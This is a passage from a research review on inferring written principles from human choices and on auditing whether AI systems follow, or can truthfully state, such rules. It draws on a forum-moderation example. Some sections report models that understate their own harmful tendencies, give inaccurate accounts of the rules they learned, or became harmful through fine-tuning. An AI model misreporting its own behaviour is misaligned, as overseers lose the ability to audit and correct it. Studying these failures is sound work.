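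Inverse Constitutional AI can also discard a preference that the choices do reveal. By default, it drops any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, however accurate it is, and it ranks broad principles above narrow ones that are more accurate. In PRISM, a principle favoring overly long answers applied to 97% of pairs and matched people's choices on 57.7% of those, while one favoring numbered lists applied to 18% and matched on 71.6%. For every 100 pairs in the dataset, the first gets about 15 more right than wrong and the second about eight, so the less accurate principle ranks higher. If only one question in 20 on the forum involves a dangerous fault, the moderators would not see a principle about warnings unless they lowered the 10% threshold.

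Operators can look for some of these gaps before anyone chooses between answers. The first two stages of Movva and colleagues' method need only the answers, so the forum could list how its draft answers differ and compare that list with what the moderators care about. If rudeness isn't on the list, the moderators can add rude drafts or write "be polite" into the constitution themselves.

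## Whether the system does what the written rule says

If the forum's moderators add "be polite" to the assistant's constitution and are happy with the finished list, they still don't know whether the assistant will follow it. In the executed design, the assistant's conduct can depart from the text wherever a model has to interpret a word or settle a conflict. In the descriptive design, nothing makes the assistant's conduct match the text.

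### Two principles, three decisions

A member asks, "Can I hold my mudguard on with a cable tie?" The assistant drafts two answers:

- Answer A: "Probably, but if it slips into the spokes it could lock the wheel."
- Answer B: "Yes, cable ties hold mudguards well."

The principle "Select the response that warns about a danger" favors A, and the principle "Select the response that gives a firm answer" favors B. Suppose the first matched 80% of the moderators' past choices and the second matched 70%.

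| Executor | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | each principle has one vote | a tie, which goes to a moderator |
| Priority vote | the principle with the better record decides | A |
| Language-model judge | it reads both principles and both answers and picks one | B, if it thinks the danger is remote |

All three executors are following the constitution, because its list of principles has no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Moderators who read only the list couldn't predict which answer the member would get.

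### The same principles under different executors

Clifford and colleagues measured how often this matters. They used three datasets of choices between two answers (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) and six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, the proposer wrote principles and the annotator voted with them, as in Inverse Constitutional AI. Software then built a constitution of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the one that most improved a majority vote on the training choices. Five executors used this constitution to predict held-out choices.

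One executor is a language-model judge, which reads the principles and both answers. The other four work only from the annotator's votes. Two are the majority and priority votes from the mudguard example, one is a decision tree (a flowchart that software learns from the votes), and one is LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. The table shows averages over the 18 combinations. The columns for refined principles show results for principles written with an improved method, described below.

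| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with the judge, original | Agreement with the judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

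Guessing would score 50%, so none of these systems reconstructs people's choices very well. With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on about 27 pairs in every 100. Each pair has only two possible answers, so one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The accuracies imply that the judge was right on about 15 of those pairs and the vote on about 11. The judge is therefore applying a somewhat different rule from the vote, not just applying the same rule more carefully, although the written principles are identical.

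### What the judge adds

Many of the original principles were too narrow to decide many comparisons. On AlpacaEval, more than half of DeepSeek's 30 principles applied to none of the test pairs, and the average pair got about two votes. The majority vote still matched 61.7% of people's choices, and the judge matched 68.0%. On PRISM, the list from GPT-4o-mini included principles about cleaning steps, earlier recipe failures and cash-flow advice, and the judge scored 66.0% with that list.

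The judge probably often picked the answer it would have preferred without the principles, and people tend to like the same answers. Advice about cleaning steps is unlikely to have guided most of its decisions. The prompt asked which response was "better overall" in light of the principles, which encouraged the judge to use its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues also conclude that part of the judge's accuracy comes from its own unwritten policy.

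They didn't test a judge with no principles, so their results can't show how large that part is. Findeis and colleagues ran that test on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher without its constitution than with it.

Ties probably also contribute to the gap between the judge and the vote. When the votes tie, the software picks the first answer, which is no better than chance because the researchers balanced the order of the answers. If a typical pair gets only two votes, ties must be common. The judge never has to pick at random, so it would have an advantage even without strong preferences of its own.

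A good score also doesn't show that a constitution is the right explanation. On PRISM, the judge using DeepSeek's list scored 65.7%, almost the same as the judge using GPT-4o-mini's. But DeepSeek's principles focused more on relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character. Two auditors who each saw only one of the lists would form different ideas of what PRISM's participants wanted.

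### When a different model reads the principles

The executors that count votes are transparent, but a language model still casts the votes. Clifford and colleagues took ten original and ten refined principles from each of the six models and had all six apply them to the same pairs. When two models both thought an original principle applied, they favored the same answer 72.2% of the time. For refined principles the figure was 73.0%. (The paper's introduction attaches 73.0% to the original principles, but its detailed results show that it belongs to the refined ones.)

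A model that applied the same principle to the same pair twice gave the same answer only 80.5% of the time, even with the randomness setting at zero. So most of the disagreement between models would remain even if the operator never changed models. Part of it may come from the annotator's prompt, which tells the model to choose an answer when it is uncertain. When the principle barely applies to a pair, the model could easily choose either answer.

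Agreement also varied widely between models. On the original principles, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek agreed with one another 78–80% of the time, about as often as a model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others only 65–67% of the time. A forum that switches to a cheaper annotator may therefore change its policy in practice, even if the written rules stay the same.

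### Refining the principles

The refinement method, ICAI+, changes only how the system finds principles:

1. The software sets aside up to 100 training choices for trying out candidates.
2. The proposer writes a batch of candidate principles.
3. The annotator applies each candidate to those choices one at a time. The software drops a candidate early if it hardly ever applies (in most setups, to fewer than 2% of the first 50 pairs) or if, after more than four votes, it has been right less than 55% of the time.
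4. If a candidate is right between 55% and 65% of the time, the proposer reads cases it got right and wrong and rewrites it with conditions or exceptions. The new version goes back to step 3.
5. The process repeats until there are 50 principles.

The early test saves money but is rough. The software drops a principle that gets at most two of its first five votes right, and a principle that is right 65% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of being dropped this way.

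Refinement brought the majority vote to within a point of the judge and raised their agreement from 73.4% to 78.4%. Clifford and colleagues take this as a sign that the new principles leave less for the judge to fill in. But refinement also raised a principle's average coverage of the test pairs across the 18 combinations from about 17% to 50%, so a typical pair got 15 votes instead of five. Fewer ties could account for much of the improvement. Much clearer wording should also have made different models agree more about what the principles favored, but that agreement rose by less than a point.

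The refined principles aren't always easier to audit, either. One favors accurate, actionable instructions unless correctness is the main concern, in which case it favors accuracy. An operator could struggle to tell how the exception differs from the rule.

### Combining rules with learned weights

A majority vote treats every principle as equally important, which is rarely what an operator wants. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, learn how much each rule should count. A language model proposes rules for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the second of two tweets got more retweets, and judges what each rule implies for each case. A statistical model then combines the judgments:

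probability of "yes" = σ(b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ)

Here zⱼ is 1 if rule j points to "yes", −1 if it points to "no", and 0 if it doesn't apply. The weight βⱼ sets how much rule j counts, b is a constant, and σ again turns the total into a probability. The fitting method pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. After each round, the language model reads the cases that the formula got most wrong and proposes more rules.

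The researchers then gave the finished rules back to a language model to test whether it could combine them better than the formula. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

| Model | Formula decides | Model decides from the rules | Model also gets the weights | Model also gets the formula's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.5% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 71.4% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
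| Qwen3-Next 80B | 69.7% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 68.5% |

The weights made the models slightly worse. Even when the prompt included the formula's answer, each model did worse than if it had copied that answer, so it must have been wrong more often than right when it departed from the formula. An operator who writes "this principle counts double" into a prompt can't assume the judge will apply that weight.

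The rules did influence the models, though. DeepSeek's accuracy averaged 64.7% without rules and 70.8% with them. Clifford and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison, which shows that a judge's accuracy can come partly from the text of the rules. The effect varied by task, and DeepSeek did slightly worse with the rules on one of the six.

The formula also lets an auditor work out how rules interact. For predicting which headline readers prefer, the method kept three rules, about surprising outcomes (weight 0.039), relatable scenarios (0.005) and urgency (zero). The urgency rule never affects the prediction. Leaving the constant aside, the relatability rule matters only when the surprise rule doesn't apply, because its weight is too small to outweigh the surprise rule. Someone who read the rules without their weights would probably have assumed that all three counted.

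But the weights reflect what past decisions favored. If warnings got a low weight because few past questions involved danger, the moderators may want to raise it by hand. The language model also still determines what each rule implies for each case, and the weights can't correct any misinterpretation.

### Can a model state the rule it has learned?

In the descriptive design, a model's account of itself may be false. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports an early test of this, mostly finished by June 2023. The researchers gave models five-word strings, such as "song rome rain snow paris", labeled according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'paris'". The models labeled new strings and then had to state the rule. To check that a model had learned the rule and not a similar one, the researchers altered some strings,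 for example by changing "paris" to "parisian".

The researchers looked at the three types of rule that each model labeled most accurately. GPT-4 stated 72% of these rules correctly and GPT-3 stated 7%, although both labeled ordinary strings almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 labeled strings, including altered ones, with over 90% accuracy for ten types of rule, but it stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still stated no rules correctly for seven of the ten types.

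These models are now very old, but the researchers' warning about interpreting success still applies. A model with the examples in its prompt can work out a plausible rule by rereading them, as any outsider could, without consulting whatever produced its labels. Correct labels also can't prove that the stated rule is complete, however many there are. Sherburn and colleagues imagine a model whose real rule is "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". Because "zyrpluk" isn't a word, no ordinary test would distinguish this rule from "contains 'lizard'".

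Stated rules matched behavior better in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. GPT-4's labels for colored shapes almost always followed the rule it stated, though that rule was often wrong. None of its final rules was right on the harder problems, where the correct rule compared a shape with others in its set.

The match may be close partly because the prompt asked for the rule before the labels, so GPT-4 could apply the rule it had just written. That would make the experiment closer to the executed design. Asking for a rule also lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about five points on both the simpler rules and the others. When it only had to label the shapes, it scored 98.7% and 73.7% respectively. An operator who asks a model to explain its decisions may therefore be auditing a slightly different system from the one that runs without explanations.

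### Stating a rule learned through fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, a model can't reread its training examples. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version imitated recipes in which software had replaced these ingredients, and the other was rewarded for leaving them out. When asked which ingredients they would use for a dish, both versions omitted all five for about 90% of dishes, compared with 4% for the model before this training.

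Agarwal also asked the models which ingredients they would avoid that a traditional chef would use. On average, the imitating version named 0.16 of the five and the rewarded version 0.07. The untrained model, which had no such rule, named 0.48. Adding 20 examples of a correct self-description to the training data didn't help.

Training may have suppressed the ingredients' names more than the models' knowledge. When asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes, the imitating version for 36% and the rewarded version for 14%. The reward penalized the ingredients' names in any context, so the model learned not to write them, even in an answer about somebody else. Similarly, a forum assistant trained never to mention a certain brand might omit it when describing its own rules.

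Another of Agarwal's tests is weak evidence that the fine-tuned models can predict case by case how they will follow their rule, because it may have used a different model. The tested model's answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient. But its recipes left out garlic only 19% of the time, which doesn't fit a model that avoids all five ingredients in 90% of its answers.

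Other results are more positive. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training corrected them. The effect was strong for models trained on trivia questions and weaker for those trained on code. A model can apparently report its general character without being able to list its rules, but an operator needs that list to audit a policy.

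Kutsyk and Zieliński cite earlier research in which models could describe a behavior they had learned from examples, but much less well when the behavior appeared only after a narrow trigger. Most moderation rules have conditions of this sort. Their add-on improves these reports by training the model to keep the learned behavior active internally while it answers questions about itself. The add-on needs the fine-tuning data, but the model sometimes reported broad harmful tendencies that weren't obvious from that data, so it wasn't just summarizing the examples.

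### Descriptions that would fit any model

A self-description can be fairly accurate and still contain nothing specific to the model that wrote it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models on nine kinds of behavior, such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. Each model predicted how often it would behave that way in different situations, and the researchers correlated these predictions with its actual behavior, on a scale where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

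| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself was therefore no better than asking it about AI in general, even for the largest recent models. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was that models reported lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent, by 15 percentage points on average.

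Blandfort and Pawar studied general tendencies, and a model fine-tuned on one forum's verdicts might have more distinctive behavior to report. They also fine-tuned some models on records of the models' own behavior. This improved the models' predictions about that behavior but also changed it, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before fine-tuning. Kutsyk and Zieliński avoid this problem by keeping the audited model frozen while they train the add-on.

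*Position* (2026) distinguishes descriptions of a general property, such as being harmless, from counterfactual descriptions, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one". Counterfactual descriptions are more useful to operators because they can test one with a single pair of cases. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that even strong models get some easy counterfactual descriptions of themselves wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a math problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine attempts out of ten and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change their answer, both models predicted that it wouldn't.

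Zeng and colleagues trained three families of open models to answer such questions better, and some of the improvement carried over to new types of question. They doubt that the models gained any special access to their own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they found that a model trained to explain its own internal computations usually did better than a different model trained to explain the same computations, even if the other model was more capable. They tested explanations of, for example, which words in a prompt affected an answer. It is an open question whether the advantage extends to explaining a whole moderation policy.

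### Checking the text against the system

The simplest remedy in the executed design is a transparent executor. With refined principles, a majority vote was only about a point less accurate than the judge, and the operator can see how each principle voted. But a transparent procedure isn't always easy to read. Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart reproducing a majority vote among d principles needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority vote among the same 29 needs only 59, because the reader goes down the list until a principle applies.

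This makes a ranked list attractive to an auditor. If the forum wrote that warnings outrank firm answers, any executor that obeys the ranking would give the same result on the mudguard question. But a ranking can't let several minor considerations outweigh a major one, which may be why priority voting scored two points below majority voting on the refined principles. The order also needs thought, because ranking principles by their past accuracy could put a trivial one about formatting above one about safety.

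Operators can also give the same written rule to two executors, or two annotators, and read the cases on which they differ. Those cases show where the wording is open to interpretation. Because a model's answers often vary between runs, the operator should run each model several times and concentrate on the differences that persist. Agreement is less informative, because two models with similar training may fill a gap in the rule in the same way, which would hide it.

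A more direct test is forward simulation, in which a reader who hasn't seen the examples predicts the system's decisions on new posts. It works for both designs, but raw accuracy is misleading because a reader who always predicts "keep" will nearly always be right. To correct for this, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a dummy predictor that always gives the most common answer. The moderators could instead use equal numbers of kept and removed posts, including plenty of near misses.

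The test also needs a second reader who predicts the system's decisions without seeing the rule, since anyone can guess that a forum removes abuse. If people get 90 posts out of 100 right with the rule and 85 without it, the rule has prevented only five of the 15 mistakes. The test is most informative when the norm is unusual, because general knowledge then helps less.

In the executed design, the moderators can also edit the text and check whether the decisions change accordingly. If they reverse the principle about firm answers so that it favors cautious ones, both principles now support answer A about the mudguard. A judge that still picks B is relying on something other than the constitution. Findeis and colleagues tested the same thing on a larger scale with reversed labels, and GPT-4o only partly followed the reversed constitution.

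Editing a descriptive rule doesn't test it, because the system doesn't use the rule. The forum could have a separate model apply the description to incoming posts, without acting on the results, and compare its verdicts with the real system's. When the verdicts differ, either the description is wrong or the separate model has misapplied it, and a moderator has to look at the post to find out which.

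## What people do with rules inferred from their examples

Comparing a written rule with a system's decisions helps only if moderators notice errors and can fix them. Researchers have studied how people write rules, label examples and correct what a model has inferred from those examples, but very few have measured whether people notice when a rule is wrong.

### Three ways to build a comment filter

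The fullest comparison of authoring methods comes from the 37 non-programmers who built YouTube comment filters for Wang and colleagues. The participants, most of them undergraduates, imagined that their videos about gun control had gone viral. Each person first marked 100 comments "keep" or "remove", so that the researchers could test the filters against that person's own preferences. Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

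- **Labeling.** The participant marks comments, and a small statistical classifier learns from the marks. Software chooses the comments with the least certain predictions for the next batch.
- **Keyword rules.** The participant lists words and phrases that a comment must or must not contain for the filter to remove it.
- **Prompts.** The participant describes unwanted comments in plain English, with examples if they like, and GPT-4 applies each description.

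The table compares the finished filters with those built by labeling. Precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed, and recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught.

| Measure | Keyword rules | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Precision | 9.7 points higher | no significant difference |
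| Recall | no significant difference | 20.5 points higher |
| F1 | no significant difference | 14.1 points higher |

Prompts caught far more of the unwanted comments, but they must also have removed more harmless ones, since accuracy didn't improve. Prompts were also the quickest method. On average, participants writing prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, reviewing 53 comments along the way, compared with 133 for labeling and 127 for keyword rules. Reviewing fewer comments matters to people who build a filter to avoid reading abuse.

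The experiment used the labels to train a much simpler model, so it doesn't show that descriptions are inherently better than labels. GPT-4 might have done well with the same labels in its prompt, as Gemini did with past decisions on Bluesky.

When participants ranked the systems for use in real life, none ranked significantly higher than the others, even though the systems' scores differed. Participants also rated labeling as less demanding and less frustrating than the other two methods, although it produced worse filters than prompts did.

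### Why people with clear intuitions preferred to label

Writing a rule requires people to turn their reactions into a general pattern, while labeling requires only one reaction at a time. One participant said they would trust the algorithm more than themselves to find trends, given their lack of time and experience. The same person found writing prompts more tiring than labeling, because they had to try out each new wording and then adjust it for some small fault. Another participant pointed out that people's preferences change without their realizing it, and that a written rule stays the same until its author revises it.

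People who already knew what they wanted complained about having to label examples. One wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. Another asked why they had to make 50 small decisions when they could just state the preference. They also worried that if all the comments they removed happened to mention Texas, the system would learn to remove comments about Texas. They had no way to check this with labels alone, but they could have read an induced rule to see whether it mentioned Texas.

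Wang and colleagues suggest combining the methods by having a language model propose descriptions based on a few labels. They didn't build this, so their study shows why people might want induced rules but not whether people could correct one.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

Participants understood the mistakes of keyword rules best, because the system highlighted the phrase that had triggered each removal. One participant preferred rules for this reason, even though prompts were "better at catching things". But when a word was abusive in one comment and harmless in another, participants could see exactly what had gone wrong and still have no good way to fix it.

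Prompts were harder to diagnose. One filter removed "Jessica is the best", and its author could only guess that something in a prompt about harmful descriptions had caused it. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but GPT-4 still didn't remove it. Several people gave up on general descriptions and instead listed words such as "stupid" and "dumb", similar to the word list the cycling forum's proposer wrote.

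Precision stayed flat or fell with both methods as the session went on. Participants mostly added new categories of unwanted comment. They found it harder to narrow the categories they had, and seldom did so. Operators may therefore struggle to repair induced rules that are too broad, because those rules need narrowing.

*ZORO* (2026), a study of programmers, is more encouraging. It describes a tool that shows people whether a coding agent has followed each of their rules, with evidence. Twelve participants reused 56 rules across two tasks. The agent applied 43 correctly in the first task. Participants refined the other 13, and the agent then applied 12 of them correctly in the second. Some of the 13 would probably have worked the second time without changes, but nobody tested this. Still, it seems easier to revise a rule after seeing where it failed. Rules about code may also be easier to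 state than rules about offensive comments.

### Inferring a writing style from edits

People also reveal their preferences when they edit a model's work. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had GPT-4o summarize short Wikipedia articles. Participants revised each summary to suit either young children watching television or busy managers. There were three conditions:

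- GPT-4o wrote every summary without using earlier edits.
- The prompt included the last five summaries, each with the participant's edited version.
- GPT-4o inferred preferences from each edit, merged them into a running list, and followed the list when it wrote the next summary.

The researchers measured how similar each summary was to the participant's edited version, so a summary that needed no changes got a perfect score.

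They first ran the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants. Both ways of using earlier edits beat the first condition after a single edit, then stopped improving. They then ran it with 30 people, who each revised ten summaries. Only the running list led to a significant improvement between the first summary and the last.

Gröner and Chiou don't trust this apparent success for written preferences. Only eight people were in the running-list condition, and all of them seemed to have cut sentences with little or no rewriting. This condition also had the longest loading times, which may have driven away the more careful participants. The researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, for rushing or leaving the first summary unchanged, and the exclusions affected this condition most. The measure also can't distinguish a good summary from a tired participant, since both lead to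 fewer edits. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation.

The simulated participants did not represent people well. Their summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's, and they rewrote the text in a more extreme and consistent style, which made their preferences easier to infer. A company that tests a rule-writing system on simulated moderators may therefore get better results than it would with real ones.

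An inferred preference can be true but useless as a rule. GPT-4o correctly wrote that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but the list of preferences didn't include the summaries' length before or after, and later summaries were no shorter. Participants never saw the list, so the study didn't test whether they would have added a word limit.

### Rules from a short conversation

A system can also ask people what they want before it writes any rules. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe a method called CLIPR, which they tested on household tasks such as choosing a drink to go with a sandwich:

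1. A language model reads sample tasks, without the right answers, and looks for preferences that the user hasn't stated yet, such as hot or cold drinks.
2. It asks the user about them until it has enough information or reaches a limit on questions.
3. It writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."
4. The system makes decisions using the rules, and the user accepts or corrects each one.
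5. If accuracy drops well below its past average, the model considers asking another question and revising the rules.
6. Software adopts the revision only if it does at least as well as the old rules on decisions that the user has already judged.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR and two earlier methods, GATE and CIPHER. Like CLIPR, GATE asks questions, but it makes decisions from the raw conversation and never writes rules. CIPHER infers preferences from the user's corrections. The researchers also ran the same kitchen tasks with a language model playing the user. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the user's preferences.

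| Method | Familiar tasks, people | Familiar tasks, simulated user | Unfamiliar tasks, people | Unfamiliar tasks, simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 97.6% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 100.0% | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 73–75% | 80.5% | about 93% |

With people, CLIPR was significantly better than both GATE and CIPHER on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar ones it was significantly better only than CIPHER. Every method did worse with people than with the simulated user. That comparison is rough, partly because GATE could ask the simulated user 15 questions and people only five. But it is consistent with the writing study, and testing only with simulated users would have made GATE look better than CLIPR on familiar tasks.

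All but one of the 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences, yet about one in six of the model's decisions on familiar tasks was wrong. The model may have misapplied accurate rules, the fixed set of preferences used for scoring may not have suited every participant, or people may have approved incomplete rules. The study can't distinguish these explanations, so the approval rate is weak evidence that the rules were right.

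The trigger in step 5 compares the system's accuracy with its past accuracy, so after the first few batches it won't detect a rule that has been wrong from the start. The forum's rule that overlooks insults to outsiders is wrong on about 0.5% of posts every month, so accuracy never drops. CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay the same, so Hyk and Saisubramanian designed its questions to correct early misunderstandings rather than follow a changing norm.

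The safeguard in step 6 is useful but incomplete. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, the software still accepted 8 of the 33 revisions the model proposed. Some of these may have been harmless, but a bad revision can pass whenever it gets all the decisions already judged right.

### Products that write rules from corrections

Some coding tools now save users' corrections as rules that the users can read. A programmer's blog post, *current state of my claude code memory files* (2026), describes how this works in Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. The programmer kept asking for a single tidy commit (a saved set of changes) and kept getting three messy ones. Since an update in late February 2026, when the user says "next time, do X", the agent saves a short text file with the rule and the reason for it. The programmer reports that the agent now gets such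 things right without a reminder more often than not, though this is one user's impression.

Google's *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub* explains how to turn off the code-review assistant's persistent memory for a given project, but not how the assistant writes its memories. It also describes a separate style guide that people write themselves.

An earlier research prototype, *ConstitutionMaker* (2023), handles cases where the user states no rule. Someone praises or criticizes a chatbot's answer, and a language model turns the reason into a principle and adds it to the chatbot's prompt. In a study with 14 participants, the researchers compared the prototype with a version in which people wrote principles without this help. They asked about the experience of writing principles, but not whether people noticed when a principle misrepresented their feedback.

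"Next time, do X" is already a rule, so Claude Code has little to infer from it. The risk of error is greater when a system has to decide whether a request was meant to last. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users statements that a model had inferred about them from their own chats. Participants rated 77% of the 215 statements as accurate and found 10% both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant objected that the model had turned a single request into a habit and wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." Another had pasted in a job advertisement, and the model treated a detail from it as a fact about them.

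The researchers' tool linked each statement to the messages it came from, which makes errors like these easier to trace. A forum could do the same by listing the verdicts that support each rule, which would make it easy to spot a rule based on only one verdict.

### When a community's rules become a prompt

Unlike a personal filter, which has to satisfy only one person, a forum's rules belong to a community. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when moderators put their policy into a prompt and let a language model enforce it. The paper is an argument without participants or data, so it identifies risks but doesn't show how often they occur.

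The company that built the model also gives it instructions, which moderators don't control and which take priority over their rules. One technical risk is that moderators may think they are setting a firm policy when the company's instructions can override it.

The other risks concern the community. Volunteer moderators learn its norms by discussing borderline posts, and they revise the rules as those norms change. If a model makes the decisions, moderators get less practice and may become worse at writing the rules. They may also start to word rules so that the model applies them correctly, until the guidelines cover only what the model can apply. Some moderators may keep the prompt secret so that people can't evade it, which leaves members without the text they need to appeal. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human moderators, and that people should remain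 accountable for decisions.

These concerns are stronger for an induced rule, because the community may never have debated it. The rule is also inferred from past decisions, so it will tend to preserve old norms. But it can also give the community something to debate, such as a habit of removing polite complaints about the moderators. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow communities for months after they adopt such rules.

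### Do readers notice a wrong rule?

The case for auditing depends on readers noticing when a rule is wrong. Apparently nobody has tested this directly by planting an error in an induced rule and counting how many readers catch it. The available evidence comes from reviews of rules with an unknown number of errors, and from experiments that planted errors in other kinds of text.

In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a model used labeled examples to write rules for distinguishing easily confused categories at Flipkart, an Indian online shop. Three of the paper's authors checked 50 rules alongside example queries and accepted 87.3% on average. They were reviewing their own system's output and had no independent record of which rules were wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they missed. The experts' ratings of Movva and colleagues' features have the same limitation.

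Reviewers from outside a project can find some errors. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten security experts to judge rules that language models had written for detecting network attacks. The models worked from descriptions of known vulnerabilities, not from decided cases. The rules were in the correct format, but the experts found faulty logic in 12% of cases and considered the rules only partly ready for use. The study can't show how many faults the experts missed.

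An older experiment measured what people miss in written principles. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements. The researchers then used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements before participants read some of them aloud and explained their ratings. For example, a statement that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now said that it should be permitted to.

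Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversals of general principles and 49% of those about current issues. The figures rise to 44% and 50% when they include people who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. People missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating. Those who described their moral opinions as strong did no better than others.

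People seem to be even worse at recognizing their own choices between AI answers. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two answers and then explained the choice. On some trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. An operator who checks an induced principle from memory may therefore accept an explanation of a choice they never made. The forum should show both answers and the recorded choice next to each principle.

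These results may underestimate how well auditors would do. The participants had not been warned about errors and had little reason to suspect a trick, while an auditor is looking for mistakes. But the planted changes were much larger than most misstatements. Someone who misses the difference between "forbidden" and "permitted" could easily miss the one between "another member" and "anyone".

*Is That Clear?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use of a language model. Participants made requests, received answers with planted violations of those requests, and could ask for changes. They named the violation in 38% of the faulty answers. When the model had first asked clarifying questions, they named it in 30%, though this difference could be due to chance. After these questions, participants named 23% of the violations closely related to a question, compared with 37% of the others. If people assume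 that a point they have discussed is settled, a method like CLIPR could make them less careful about the rules that came from its questions.

### An experiment that would test auditing directly

Researchers have identified the same gap in a neighboring field. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) proposes planting database queries that run normally but return the wrong result, then measuring how often users catch them and how often they are confident in a wrong one. A similar experiment for induced rules could work as follows:

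1. Moderators rule on 100 posts from their own forum, including many near misses, and rule on them again a week later. The researchers keep only the posts on which a moderator gave the same verdict both times.
2. The researchers write rules that fit these stable verdicts, then make faulty versions of some of them. One version might add a condition, another might drop an exception, and another might leave out a group of people. Each faulty version contradicts several of the moderator's verdicts.
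3. The moderator reads a mixture of sound and faulty rules, without knowing how many are faulty. For each one, they accept, edit or reject it and state how confident they are.
4. The researchers randomly assign moderators to see the rule alone, the rule with the cases behind it, or the rule with posts chosen to separate it from similar rules. A fourth group sees those chosen posts and the system's verdicts on them, but no rule.
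5. The researchers record how many faulty rules people catch, how many sound ones they reject, and whether their edits correct the verdicts on posts they haven't seen during the review.

A test of whether moderators can spot faulty rules must also include sound ones, because a moderator who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose 30 of 100 rules are faulty, and moderators reject 60% of the faulty rules and 20% of the sound ones. They accept 68 rules, of which 12 are faulty, so their review reduces the share of faulty rules from 30% to about 18%. They also reject 14 sound rules.

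The experiment could be fairly small. Each group would need to make about 100 judgments of faulty rules to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%, or somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to be similar. If each moderator read four faulty rules, 30 or 40 moderators per group might be enough.

The analysis should separate the kinds of error, because omissions will probably be harder to catch. A reader can question a condition on the page but has to think of a missing one unprompted. The comparison with the fourth group matters most. If its members find as many errors as the moderators who read the rules, operators can audit a system just as well by checking its decisions on carefully chosen posts, and the written rule adds little.
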